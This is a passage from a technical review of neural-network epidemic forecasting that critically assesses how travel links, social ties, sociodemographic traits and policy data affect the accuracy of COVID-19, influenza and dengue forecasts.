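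Dividing by the number of users gives small places a disproportionately large weight. Suppose people in one state have 3 million friendships with a state of 30 million users and 100,000 friendships with a state of 500,000 users. The smaller state gets twice the weight of the larger one, despite having a thirtieth of the friendships. Multiplying each $a_{ij}$ by $U_j$ would weight the states by number of friendships, which is probably closer to the number of contacts.

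Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, used the index in an LSTM for US counties, which they called COVID-LSTM. It had ten inputs. Two came from the county's own cases and two from cases in socially connected counties, four described movement within the county, and two were temperatures. Lucas and colleagues trained ten copies from different random starts and used the median forecast. Over 17 weeks from the end of October 2020, the MAE in weekly cases per county was as follows:

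| Model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-LSTM | 87.3 | 111.0 | 121.5 | 133.2 |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 78.8 | 121.9 | 155.4 | 183.3 |
| Persistence baseline | 91.1 | 139.6 | 180.1 | 214.6 |
| Facebook's recurrent network | 98.3 | 157.0 | 192.1 | 213.1 |
| Google and Harvard's compartmental model | 136.1 | 200.9 | 259.9 | 321.3 |

COVID-LSTM had a 27% lower error than the Hub's ensemble at four weeks. Part of this gain may be due to hindsight, because the Hub's teams forecast in real time and Lucas and colleagues tested their network afterwards. Wang and colleagues point out that Lucas and colleagues also did not train a version without the friendship links, so it is unknown how much the links contributed. Covariates alone can't explain the gain, because Facebook's recurrent network also used mobility data, along with sociodemographic and policy data,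 and did no better than repeating the last week's count.

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on COVID-LSTM, later ran the missing comparison for hospital admissions. They trained three versions of their network, each an ensemble of 15 models. The first used only the state's own cases and admissions. The second added a weighted average of admissions per 10,000 people in other states, and the third added both that average and the equivalent one for cases. They made 28-day forecasts on ten weekly dates from 6 December 2021 to 7 February 2022, during the Omicron wave.

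| Inputs from other states | MAE | RMSE | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.67 | 132.24 | 32.6% |
| Admissions | 65.70 | 111.66 | 26.7% |
| Admissions and cases | 127.25 | 217.47 | 51.8% |

The gain from linked admissions grew with the horizon, from none on the first day to a reduction in MAE of about 23 admissions per state by day 28. This would be expected if admissions in other states help predict the wave's course, since a state's admissions tomorrow depend mostly on its admissions today. With linked admissions, the 15 models' forecasts were also closer to each other on nine of the ten dates.

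Until 27 December, the version that added linked cases did about as well as the one with linked admissions alone, and sometimes slightly better. Its error then grew sharply in January, as admissions peaked and began to fall.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the relationship between cases and admissions. There were 13.4 reported cases per admission during the Delta wave and 28.5 during Omicron. A model that had learned the Delta ratio would forecast about 213 admissions from 2,850 cases, while the Omicron ratio gives 100. The network had little chance to learn the new ratio in time, because it could learn to forecast admissions 28 days ahead only from examples whose outcomes were already known. On 3 January, the inputs for the latest such example ended on 6 December, before most of the Omicron wave.

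They also blame home tests, which did not appear in the official counts. Uncounted home tests would by themselves lower the number of reported cases per admission, so they cannot explain why that number doubled. Home testing could still have made case counts less reliable, especially if it spread faster in some states than in others.

Neither point fully explains the damage, because all three versions received the state's own cases, which had the same problems. Perhaps a second case series that closely followed the first led the network to rely more on cases overall, so the change in the ratio harmed its forecasts more. A version without any case data would have tested this.

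The evidence that linked admissions help is more convincing, but it comes from a single wave. Wang and colleagues tested the full model on both the Delta and Omicron waves but ran the ablation only for Omicron, and their ten forecast periods overlap heavily. They also did not compare the friendship weights with a plain national average. If the average had worked equally well, the gain would have come from knowing the state of the national wave rather than from social ties.

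Linked admissions from other states account for only about 31% of the network's lead over the Forecast Hub ensemble, which had an MAE of 108.08 on the same dates. Even without those data, the network would have been more accurate than the ensemble. The scoring also favoured the network, since Wang and colleagues compared all forecasts with a seven-day average of admissions, while the Hub's teams had forecast the daily counts.

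In the same study, Google searches for COVID-19 terms and symptoms improved forecasts slightly while admissions were rising but made them worse at and after the peak. Wang and colleagues suspect that people with influenza were searching for the same symptoms.

### Recurrent networks built around travel flows

A weighted average adds information from other places to the input. The diffusion convolutional recurrent neural network (DCRNN), which its developers designed for road traffic, builds the links into the recurrent update. Let each row of $U_t$ hold one place's inputs and each row of $H_t$ its hidden state. In simplified form, the update is

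$$H_t = \tanh\big(\bar A\, U_t\, W + \bar A\, H_{t-1}\, V + b\big)$$

where $\bar A$ contains the link weights $w_{ij}$. It also needs a link from each place to itself, or the place's own history would drop out. Because $\bar A$ multiplies the hidden states too, information can travel one link further at every step. An outbreak in Seattle could affect the forecast for Boston through Chicago, even if the network had no direct link between Seattle and Boston.

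Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *DeepGLEAM*, used a DCRNN to correct GLEAM, a large simulation that divides the world into more than 3,200 areas and moves people between them by commuting and air travel. The DCRNN received the past errors of GLEAM's death forecasts for the 50 US states and forecast the next errors. Its links were the average daily numbers of air passengers between states. The data ran from 24 May to 12 September 2020, and the RMSE was as follows:

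| Horizon | GLEAM alone | GLEAM with DCRNN correction | Neural network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 73.59 | 66.03 | 239.94 |
| 2 weeks | 65.46 | 57.67 | 213.31 |
| 3 weeks | 73.75 | 70.12 | 189.49 |
| 4 weeks | 70.16 | 70.75 | 161.88 |

The correction cut the error by 10–12% in the first two weeks but did not reduce it at four weeks. Without the simulation, the neural network did very badly, which is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues had only about 25 training examples.

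They did not run the correction without the passenger network, so the network's contribution is unknown. It may well be small, because GLEAM already simulates flights. The extra links can help only if GLEAM's errors also spread along air routes, for instance because it underestimates a variant that travellers carry. The fitting method made a larger difference than adding the correction. Averaging 25 sets of network weights, drawn at random in proportion to how well they fitted the data, lowered GLEAM's RMSE by an average of 17%, compared with 6.6% for a single set.

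A diffusion model by Roy, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) appears to provide better evidence for flows. In *Deep diffusion-based forecasting of COVID-19 by incorporating network-level mobility information*, they built a network of 300 US counties from SafeGraph data and linked two counties on any day with more than 200 visits between them. A graph layer mixed the mobility data of linked counties, and an LSTM used the result to forecast cases and deaths for the next seven days. For cases, the model's RMSE divided by the average count was 0.091, compared with 0.170 for the LSTM-based DeepAR.

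But Roy and colleagues gave DeepAR the same mobility covariates, so the flows can't account for the gap. A more likely reason is that their model combines five bell curves into one forecast distribution, which suits counts that jump when a county reports several days at once. For deaths, the two models were nearly equal, at 0.051 and 0.054.

Roy and colleagues also argue that models with mobility data beat those without, but their results are mixed. A DCRNN with mobility data had a case error of 0.323, while SARIMAX, a classical statistical model, had 0.210. They compared their own model with and without mobility data only in plots of error and fit during training, where the error fell more smoothly with mobility data. They give no final errors for the two versions.

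Two features of the test make all these errors smaller than they would be in practice. First, the model forecasts cumulative totals. If a county's total grows by 1% a day, repeating the last total for a week gives an average error of about 4%, compared with 3.5% for DeepAR. Second, there is leakage, because Roy and colleagues' equations use mobility data up to the end of the week being forecast.

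*Examining COVID-19 Forecasting using Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2020) also connected US counties by travel flows, in this case from Google. It reports that mobility data "add significant lift" to forecasts based on past cases and deaths. The mobility data included both the flows and Google's mobility levels, so either could have produced the gain.

*MiCA* made a broader comparison, testing a DCRNN against three ordinary recurrent networks (a simple one, a GRU and an LSTM) on COVID-19 cases, COVID-19 deaths, influenza and dengue. The DCRNN had the highest RMSE on every dataset, although for dengue the differences were within the variation between training runs. For deaths, its RMSE was 2.41, compared with 1.58 for the GRU. The architectures differ in more than their use of links between places, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those links. It suggests that any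 benefit from them was too small to make up for the difficulty of training the larger model.

### Adding links cautiously

Graph layers did not significantly improve Guo and colleagues' transformers. Members of the same group then took a more cautious approach in *MiCA*, using a small add-on that can mix data between places but initially has very little effect.

An algorithm called PCMCI builds the underlying network from daily or weekly changes in each region's mobility, not from counts of trips. It tests whether earlier changes in one region help to predict later changes in another, after allowing for the other regions. The links that pass the test at the 5% level form a matrix $S$. *MiCA* calls these links causal, but two states that closed their offices a few days apart could be linked even if nobody travelled between them.

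If $Z$ holds the model's internal description of each region, the add-on changes it to

$$Z' = \text{LayerNorm}\big(Z + \lambda\,(G \odot S)\,Z\,W\big), \qquad \lambda = \ln(1+e^{\theta})$$

where LayerNorm rescales the result. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall influence of other regions. Training starts with a negative $\theta$, so $\lambda$ is small and grows only if mixing lowers the error. The matrix $G$ contains a value between 0 and 1 for each link, which lets the model weaken unreliable links one by one. Two penalties, on $\lambda^2$ and on the size of $G$, discourage it from using more links than it needs.

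*MiCA* reports an average error reduction of 7.5%, which is the mean of a 5.6% reduction in RMSE and a 9.4% reduction in MAE. This average hides a large difference between the two models that received the add-on. One was DLinear, a very simple linear forecaster, and the other was a version of the transformer PatchTST without its attention layers. Neither is recurrent. The RMSE changed as follows:

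| Data | PatchTST without attention | DLinear |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 49 US states | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| COVID-19 deaths, 49 US states | −3.7% | −17.4% |
| Influenza, 49 US states | −4.2% | −15.2% |
| Dengue, 27 Brazilian municipalities | −0.2% | −4.6% |

The stronger model improved by only 2.2% on average, and for COVID-19 cases neither model's accuracy changed by more than the variation between runs. The choice of model mattered far more. Without mobility data, the modified PatchTST had a 16% lower RMSE for COVID-19 cases than the GRU.

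Even the 2.2% gain comes partly from the new weights that the add-on gives the model, rather than from mobility. *MiCA* separates the two effects with a test much like the placebo covariates described earlier. It replaces $S$ with an identity matrix, which keeps the extra weights but removes every link between regions. The RMSE of the modified PatchTST rose by only 0.5%, so most of its gain seems to come from the extra weights. For DLinear it rose by 6.1%, which suggests that the links do help a model that has no other way to combine regions.

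The influenza and dengue results also have limited relevance to ordinary forecasting because the horizons are so long. All the models forecast 7, 14, 21 and 28 steps ahead, and a step is a week for these two diseases. The large gain for influenza therefore comes from forecasts seven to 28 weeks ahead. At that range, the links may help mainly by averaging out noise in the seven weeks of data the model receives.

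### Links learned from case data

A model can also learn its links from the disease data, since places whose counts rise and fall together are probably connected in some way. *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting* combines this with travel data in STOEP, its compartmental model with rates from neural networks. Its link matrix is

$$A = A_{\text{flows}} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \alpha\, \langle r_i, e_j \rangle$$

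The vector $r_i$ summarises the recent shape of the case curve in region $i$, and $e_j$ is a trainable embedding of region $j$. Their product is large if curves like the current one in region $i$ have tended to occur alongside a strong link to region $j$. Since $\alpha$ starts at zero, training begins with the flows alone and adds the correction only if it helps. STOEP's neural networks are mainly convolutional, so it is not a recurrent model either.

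The correction lowered the RMSE by 8.3% for influenza in 11 Chinese cities, so flows alone did not fully show which cities' data were useful. The experiment does not include a model with learned links and no flows, so it cannot show how much flows add to case data.

The same tests included AGCRN, a recurrent network based on the GRU that learns all its links from the case data, whereas a DCRNN needs a network from outside. For COVID-19 in 47 Japanese prefectures, AGCRN was more accurate, with an RMSE of 253.5 against 344.3 for the DCRNN. For influenza in the Chinese cities, the DCRNN was more accurate, with 80.7 against 140.2. AGCRN did hardly better there than a basic compartmental model (149.4), so it seems to have learned almost nothing useful. Two years of influenza data from 11 cities contain few waves, and links learned from so few are likely to reflect chance.

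Comparing two of the compartmental models comes closer to isolating the effect of the flows. One treats each region separately, and the other, MetaSIR, moves people between regions according to the mobility data. MetaSIR's RMSE was 16% lower in Japan and 8% lower for Chinese influenza. The influenza gain came entirely from short horizons, as MetaSIR was 40% better at three days but 35% worse at 14 days. Both models were much less accurate than STOEP, so the flows may have given MetaSIR information that a neural network can already learn from past cases.

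### Amount of movement or position in the network

Ilami, Cao and Heydari (2025), in *Network Topology Matters, But Not Always*, tested whether travel flows still help once a model has local case counts. They used linear regressions, not neural networks, to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in Massachusetts towns from April 2020 to April 2021. They built a new travel network for each week from SafeGraph data and used it to measure the amount of movement within each town and the town's betweenness, which is high if the town lies on many of the shortest routes between other towns.

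They multiplied each measure by the number of cases in Massachusetts, so that a statewide rise could affect some towns more than others. The table gives the share of variance that the models explained when forecasting one week ahead, in weeks left out of the fitting.

| Inputs | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Statewide cases | 59.8% |
| Statewide cases and betweenness | 82.9% |
| Statewide cases and movement within the town | 89.1% |
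| Statewide cases and both measures | 89.2% |
| The town's own cases last week | 89.9% |
| The town's own cases, statewide cases and movement within the town | 90.4% |

The amount of movement predicted cases better than a town's position in the network, and adding position to a model that already included movement improved it very little. When the model also included the town's own cases, neither measure helped much. The best model explained half a percentage point more of the variance, equivalent to an RMSE about 3% lower. Adding betweenness alone made the forecasts slightly worse.

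Ilami and colleagues explain the contrast with a short derivation. Remove each town's average and write

$$y_{i,t+1} = \phi\, y_{i,t} + \eta\, M_t Z_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

where $M_t$ is the number of statewide cases and $Z_{i,t}$ is the network measure. If the model does not have $y_{i,t}$, the product $M_t Z_{i,t}$ has to account for all the differences between towns in a given week. If it does, only the part of $Z_{i,t}$ that is unrelated to current cases can still help. Well-connected towns tend to have many cases already, so that part is small.

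When the models lacked town case counts, the large gain from movement data may partly reflect town size rather than travel. The models forecast numbers of cases, not cases per person, and when cases double across the state, Boston gains far more of them than a village does. Larger towns are bound to have more movement within them, so the models can use that movement to scale the statewide trend to each town. Multiplying statewide cases by population might have worked nearly as well. Town size could also explain why the amount of movement worked better than betweenness, which depends less directly on size.

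Ilami and colleagues repeated the analysis on simulated epidemics, in which they knew that infections spread along the network. Betweenness raised the explained variance from 55% to 88% when the model had no local case counts, but every network measure made the forecasts slightly worse when those counts were included. So even when travel is known to spread the disease, last week's local cases can already contain nearly all the information that the network would add to a one-week forecast.

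Forecasters often have data between the two extremes, because local counts arrive late or cover only large areas. Ilami and colleagues recommend network data for such cases. The gain was also greatest in the first wave, when past cases elsewhere in the state were a poor guide to any one town. Adding the network measures to statewide cases raised the explained variance from 53% to 87% in that wave and from 81% to 92% in the second.

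## Sociodemographic inputs

Few researchers have trained a recurrent network both with and without data on age, income, density or health. In the most direct comparison, adding 33 such variables lowered an LSTM's loss by only about 1%. Most other studies add these variables along with mobility or policy data and report only the combined result.

### What a fixed trait adds

Suppose a dense county and a rural county each report 100 cases per 100,000 people this week. Next week the dense county will report 150 and the rural one 110. A network that receives only this week's count must give both the same forecast, and its best choice is 130, which misses each by 20. Now let the growth factor depend on a trait $s_p$, which is 1 for the dense county and 0 for the rural one:

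$$\hat y_{p,t+1} = (g_0 + g_1 s_p)\, y_{p,t}$$

With $g_0 = 1.1$ and $g_1 = 0.4$, both forecasts are exact. If the modeller trains on the dense county alone, $s_p$ is always 1, so the data determine only the sum $g_0 + g_1 = 1.5$. A model without the trait could learn 1.5 as a single constant.

Density is also less useful if the network receives a longer history of case counts. If the dense county had 67 cases last week and the rural one had 91, the counts already show that cases are growing by about 50% in the dense county and 10% in the rural one. Density then helps only if those growth rates are about to change in a way that depends on density. Traits therefore help most when counts are too low or too noisy to show a trend. They might also help a network weight other inputs, since mobility data seem to improve forecasts less in poorer counties.

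If the dense county is also the richer one, income separates the two counties as well as density does, and the network may rely on either. If case numbers depend on density but the network has learned to use income, it will forecast 110 cases for a third county that is dense but poor, where the true number is 150. The error would not show up in the two training counties.

### When traits become name tags

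The more traits there are per place, the easier it is to find such accidental explanations. In a linear model, $k$ traits made of random numbers explain on average a share

$$\frac{k}{P-1}$$

of the variance in any quantity across $P$ places. *EpiWorld* uses 17 fixed traits for each US state, including poverty, health insurance, social vulnerability and the shares of Democrats and Republicans. Across 50 states, 17 columns of random numbers would explain about 35% of the differences in, say, the height of the last winter wave. The share is about 30% for 33 traits in 110 cities, and 1% for the six traits that Hssayeni and colleagues used in 531 counties.

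Unlike a linear model, a neural network can use density alone as a label to identify a county and reproduce its past waves.

A learned label for each place can work well when a model forecasts places it was trained on. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019) took the river-flow LSTM of Kratzert and colleagues and replaced the basins' static traits with a learned label (a place embedding) for each basin. The labels matched the traits' median score of 0.73, and using both did not raise it. It is unclear from these scores whether the original network had learned how soil and terrain affect a river or only how to recognise the basins.

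Holding out whole counties during training can show whether a network has learned how sociodemographic traits relate to the epidemic or is only using them to identify each county. With 100 counties, a researcher could train on 80, forecast the other 20, and repeat this five times so that each county is left out once. The network was not trained on the held-out counties, so traits can lower the error there only if their relationship with the epidemic carries over from other counties. The forecasts should also cover later dates than the training data, because neighbouring counties share waves.

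A placebo test can show whether the network uses sociodemographic traits as labels to identify counties. Before training, the researcher gives each county the complete list of another county's traits, so each list is still unique but describes the wrong place. If the swapped traits lower the error in the counties the network was trained on as much as the real ones do, the network is using them as labels.

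Hssayeni and colleagues validated their model on held-out counties, which came close to the first test. But they never removed the traits from the model, so the validation doesn't show whether age or density improved forecasts in those counties.

### One trait at a time in 110 cities

Fox and colleagues tested the traits separately from other covariates. Their LSTM, AICov, forecast daily cases and deaths in 110 US metropolitan areas that each had more than 500 reported cases by 15 April 2020, using data from 1 February to 25 May. They trained it with no traits, with each of 33 traits alone, and with all 33 together. The traits included chronic illnesses, smoking, hospital beds, race, poverty and population density.

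They tested each trait on its own with input windows of three, four and five days, repeated each experiment ten times, and listed the best model for each trait. The table shows some of the results for cases and each trait's correlation with the case rates that a fitted LSTM gave for the period up to 11 May. The errors are in the network's rescaled units.

| Trait added | Sum of absolute errors | RMSE | Correlation with case rate |
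|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.26 | 0.0549 | – |
| Population density | 7.94 | 0.0554 | −0.30 |
| Health insurance, first entry | 8.07 | 0.0552 | 0.02 |
| Number of hospitals | 8.26 | 0.0546 | 0.07 |
| Health insurance, second entry | 8.34 | 0.0546 | 0.02 |
| Smoking | 8.75 | 0.0537 | 0.19 |
| Binge drinking | 9.32 | 0.0543 | 0.03 |
| Obesity | 9.50 | 0.0545 | 0.20 |

Population density lowered the summed error by 14%, and 29 of the 33 traits gave a lower summed error than the version without any. But population density raised the RMSE by 1%, and no trait changed it by more than 3%.

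Health insurance appears twice in the list, apparently by accident, and the two entries have identical correlations with cases and deaths. The errors of the two models that use them differ by 3% for cases and by 20% for deaths (20.43 and 24.61). The gap for deaths can't come from the trait. The models' input windows differed by a day, and the rest of the gap is presumably due to random variation in training.

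Luck could also partly explain why so many unrelated traits seemed to improve the case forecasts. All 33 comparisons use the same baseline model without traits, so if its ten repetitions happened to go badly, almost any trait would look useful. Testing a column of random numbers would have shown how much an uninformative input could appear to improve the forecasts. For deaths, Fox and colleagues found that only smoking and an overall index of social vulnerability helped.

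Using all 33 traits lowered the loss by about 1%, and Fox and colleagues call the improvements modest. By comparison, removing dropout lowered the loss by about 16%, though they kept dropout to guard against overfitting. They also name five traits that each reduced the loss by at least 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the 1% reduction from the full set. One of the five is binge drinking, which gave a higher summed error than using no traits.

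Fox and colleagues held out a random 20% of the data rather than whole cities. Even the 1% gain may therefore come partly from the model using sociodemographic inputs to identify individual cities, and the gain could disappear in a city outside the training data.

### Traits combined with other inputs

Ray, Jank and colleagues (2023) claim the largest gain in accuracy. In *An LSTM + Model for Managing Epidemics*, they extended an LSTM to accept static data and used it to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in a major US metropolitan area. The model combined measures of the population's vulnerability with mobility indices from a phone-data company. They report that it was 2.5 times as accurate as competing models.

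That figure compares complete models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the vulnerability score. The gain could come from the mobility data, the admissions data from a group of local hospitals, or the network's design. In a single metropolitan area, a vulnerability score can help only if the model distinguishes smaller areas within it. Otherwise the score is a constant, like density in the one-county example.

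In *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*, Google's forecasters compared a compartmental model whose rates depended on static and time-varying covariates with a version whose rates were constant. The covariates improved the percentage error by 1.6% ± 2.9% for deaths and 2.2% ± 3.7% for confirmed cases. Both gains are smaller than their margins of uncertainty, and demographic data can account for only part of them because the ablation mixed several kinds of covariate. Arık and colleagues' earlier ablation of the same kind of model showed much larger gains, but on only three forecast dates. In the newer study, training the model partly on its own forecasts improved the error for deaths by 34.9%, far more than the covariates did.

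Ramchandani, Fan and Mostafavi (2020), in *DeepCOVIDNet*, ranked individual traits by their importance to the forecast. Their network, which is not recurrent, predicted which of four ranges each US county's weekly rise in cases would fall into, and was right 64% of the time in the second half of June 2020. They then randomised one input at a time and recorded how far the accuracy fell. Past growth in cases mattered most, but population density and several vulnerability scores were also among the leading inputs.

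This was measured on part of the training data, where a network can benefit from what it has memorised about each county. Randomising density would remove some of the information that identifies a county, which would lower accuracy even if density had no bearing on future cases.

More recent work also combines inputs. *EpiWorld*, for instance, uses its 17 state traits together with 14 weekly series.

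### Social vulnerability in a graph network

Vulnerability data can also determine which places a model treats as alike. Qin (2023), in *Data-Driven Fine-Grained Epidemic Modeling via Graph Neural Networks*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, tried this with Cola-GNN, a graph model that uses a recurrent network to learn how strongly places influence each other. The original model also receives a map of which counties share a border. Qin replaced the map with a measure of social similarity based on 18 traits, most of them from the US government's Social Vulnerability Index, such as poverty, unemployment, disability and crowded housing. After rescaling each trait to lie between 0 and 1, the similarity of counties $i$ and $j$ is

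$$a_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s_i - s_j \rVert}{18}$$

where the numerator is the straight-line distance between their lists of traits.

Qin used three datasets of daily COVID-19 cases, each starting in April 2020. One covered 48 California counties for 18 months, and the other two covered 753 US counties for 18 and 12 months. The table gives the RMSE with the border map first, then with social similarity.

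| Days ahead | California | US, 18 months | US, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 → 82 | 70 → 99 | 26 → 23 |
| 5 | 206 → 215 | 89 → 97 | 145 → 121 |
| 7 | 227 → 227 | 79 → 87 | 99 → 166 |
| 14 | 368 → 370 | 138 → 195 | 334 → 210 |
| 28 | 441 → 426 | 177 → 172 | 728 → 317 |

Adding social similarity lowered the error in six of the fifteen tests and raised it in eight. In the 28-day forecasts it lowered the error in all three datasets, but by only about 3% in two of them. In the third, the error fell from 728 to 317. That drop was large because the original model had failed, with a correlation of −0.11 between its forecasts and actual cases. StemGNN, another graph model in the thesis, had an error of 307 on the same dataset without vulnerability data.

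This is a fairly clean test of demographic data because Qin changed nothing else, but it compares them with a map of borders rather than with no extra information. Qin trained each version from a single random start, so some of the differences in accuracy may be due to chance, and Qin describes the improvement as inconsistent. The training and test data covered the same counties, but the test data came from later dates.

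Even the 28-day gains may have little to do with vulnerability. The similarity formula divides the distance between two lists of 18 numbers by 18, but because the numbers lie between 0 and 1, that distance is at most $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$, and similarity never falls below 0.76. After rescaling for use in the model, the largest weight among the 48 Californian counties is 0.024, while equal weights would each be 1/48, or 0.021. The social map is therefore close to a plain average over all counties, which could steady a long-range forecast whatever the counties' poverty rates. Dividing by 4.2 instead would have given the differences between counties more influence.

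### Explaining severity and forecasting next week

Sociodemographic inputs can improve a forecast that starts from recent case counts only if they help predict how those counts will change. Much of the argument for using them relies instead on evidence that they explain why the pandemic was worse in some places than in others. Suppose crowded housing gives one city twice the case rate of another throughout a wave. Crowding explains the difference, but a forecast that starts from last week's counts already includes it.

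In Fox and colleagues' results, obesity had a correlation of 0.20 with the case rate, but adding it raised the summed error slightly. The number of hospitals had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding it lowered the error by 11%. Given how noisy those errors are, the correlations are probably of little use for predicting which traits will help a forecast.

Hssayeni and colleagues found that average daily cases doubled when they raised the minimum share of residents aged 14 to 44 from 10% to 20%, and tripled at 30%. Their LSTM's forecasts followed the same pattern, which they took as a sign that it had captured the effect of age. But the network also received each county's past cases, so it could have reproduced the pattern without age data. A model that repeated the last two weeks' total could have done the same. The pattern may also reflect county size, because the figures are case counts,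 not rates per person.

*Exploring Socioeconomic Status as a Global Determinant of COVID-19 Prevalence* used schooling, life expectancy and national income to predict country-level cases in 2021. These indicators explained at most 44% of the variance without 2020 case counts, while a single indicator combined with those counts explained 71–76%. A forecaster working a week ahead has much more recent counts, so such indicators have less to add.

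Traits may matter more before a place has much history. *condLSTM-Q* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) forecast daily COVID-19 deaths in US counties two weeks ahead with an LSTM whose starting state depended on fixed traits. This design had a 17–25% lower loss than one that repeated the same traits at every step, so a poor result for demographic data may partly reflect how they enter the network. To measure each trait's importance, Jo and colleagues shuffled its values between counties and recorded how much the loss rose in May, July and October 2020.

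The traits generally mattered most in May, when the network had only a short series of deaths to learn from. Economic output and deaths from heart disease ranked highest then. By October, the highest-ranked traits were population, mortality in earlier years and the number of people eligible for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Most of these figures are larger in more populous counties, a problem Jo and colleagues note for economic output. The network may have used them mainly to scale its predictions to county size, which would be less necessary in a model of deaths per 100,000 people.

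Past cases and deaths remained the most important time series in all three months. Jo and colleagues did not report a version trained without the traits, so the value of knowing a county's size or health in May 2020 is still uncertain. A network without those data might have estimated the size of a large county from its first few weeks of deaths, but it would have had little information about a county that had not yet reported any deaths.

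## Policy inputs

Policy data have lowered forecast error in a few tests, but those tests used compartmental models rather than recurrent networks. In some of them, researchers gave the model the restrictions actually in force during the weeks it was forecasting. The best-known recurrent network with policy inputs, an LSTM from 2020, beat four simpler models, but its developers did not compare it with a version without policy data.

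### From rules to numbers

The Oxford tracker rates each type of restriction daily with a whole number. For schools, 0 means no measures, 1 a recommendation to close, 2 an order for some schools to close and 3 an order for all schools to close. Limits on gatherings run from 0 to 4, where 4 is a restriction on gatherings of ten people or fewer. The Oxford team updated the record daily from March 2020 to December 2022, according to *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* (2024). Forecasters in a new epidemic would need someone to start a similar record.

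The stringency index is the average of nine scores. Eight cover schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, internal movement and international travel, and the ninth covers public information campaigns. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* gives the formula for each score:

$$I_j = 100 \times \frac{v_j - 0.5\,(F_j - f_j)}{N_j}$$

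Here $v_j$ is the policy's level and $N_j$ its highest possible level. $F_j$ is 1 if the tracker records whether the rule is national or local, and $f_j$ is 1 if it is national. A policy at level 0 scores zero. An order for some schools to close scores 66.7 if it applies nationwide and 50 if it applies in one region, a difference of 1.9 points in the index. The index is the same whether that region is Paris or a rural area.

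The index also loses information by weighting its components equally. A full information campaign adds 11.1 points, as much as closing every school. *Integrating adaptive human behavior* simulated two alternatives to the policies France followed in December 2020, closing all schools or postponing the relaxation of restrictions by a week. Both had an average index of 74.5, but closing schools cut contacts by 15.9% and hospital admissions by 11.4%, while postponing the relaxation cut them by 2.9% and 5.3%.

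A network can receive the separate scores instead, which adds few weights. But the scores are still coarse. Level 3 for gatherings covers every limit from 11 to 100 people, so cutting the limit from 100 to 15 doesn't change the score. Missing records can also look like an absence of rules, as when Zehtabian, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2021) filled missing policy values with zeros in *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic*.

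None of these numbers measures compliance. In France between March 2020 and July 2021, the weekly index had a correlation of −0.69 with contacts estimated from mobility data, so it accounted for just under half of their variance. Its link with infections is probably weaker still, because policy affects infections through mobility.

Policies can also appear later than they should when modellers convert daily records to weekly ones. France's second lockdown began on Friday 30 October 2020. *Integrating adaptive human behavior* used each policy's most common level in the week, so the lockdown appears in its data only from Monday 2 November. Daily data avoid that delay but do not show when people first heard about the lockdown and began to change their plans.

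### Forecasts and what-if questions

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, separate two uses of an epidemic model: forecasting what will happen, and estimating what would happen under a different policy. A forecast has to allow for the fact that nobody knows what governments will do:

$$P(y_{t+H} \mid D_t) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid D_t)\, P(y_{t+H} \mid a, D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is everything known at time $t$ and $a$ is one possible course of policy. Suppose a lockdown has a 60% chance of happening, and there will be 1,000 admissions in week four with it and 2,000 without it. The average forecast is 1,400, and a good forecast range would include both outcomes. A model that simply assumes a lockdown would forecast 1,000, which is right only if the lockdown comes.

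A what-if forecast takes the policy as given. *When and How to Lift the Lockdown?* (Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2020) combines a compartmental model with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting flexible curves, to forecast deaths under any policy the user chooses. It estimates that locking down a week earlier would have saved 13,827 lives in the United Kingdom by 8 May 2020. Nobody can check that estimate, because the earlier lockdown did not happen. Zehtabian and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a forecasting contest that used the Oxford data. The organisers could compare first-phase forecasts with actual cases, but in the final phase teams chose restrictions, and the organisers could not use real data to test how well those would have worked.

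### Why strict rules can seem to raise cases

Governments usually tighten restrictions when cases rise. This dependence of policy on the epidemic, called policy endogeneity, makes the effect of policy hard to learn.

Suppose strict rules cut weekly growth by 20%. In one region, cases would multiply by 1.5 each week without restrictions, so the government imposes strict rules and cases multiply by 1.2. In another, cases are stable and the government imposes no rules. A model given only the policies would associate strict rules with 20% faster growth.

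Policy can vary for other reasons too, which makes its effect easier to learn. Let $u$ be how fast cases would grow without restrictions. The government sets strictness $s = ku + e$, where $e$ stands for reasons unrelated to the outbreak, and actual growth is $u - bs$. A regression of growth on strictness then finds a slope of

$$\frac{k\,\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)} - b$$

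With $b = 0.3$, $k = 1$ and both variances equal to 1, the slope is $0.5 - 0.3 = +0.2$, so strict rules seem to speed up the epidemic. If the variance of $e$ is 9, the slope is $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, which at least has the right sign. Zehtabian and colleagues list local politics, popular opinion and influential personalities among the influences on restrictions, all of which could contribute to $e$.

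Giving the network past case counts helps, because it can then compare places with the same recent growth but different rules. This doesn't solve the problem entirely, because ministers also act on information that case counts may not show, such as a hospital's warning that it is running out of beds.

A network that associates stricter rules with more cases has the wrong sign for the effect of policy, but this can be harmless or even useful for forecasting. If governments tighten rules on early news of a wave, a network that has learned this pattern will forecast better as long as governments keep reacting the same way. However, the same network may wrongly predict fewer cases if it is used to estimate the effect of lifting a lockdown.

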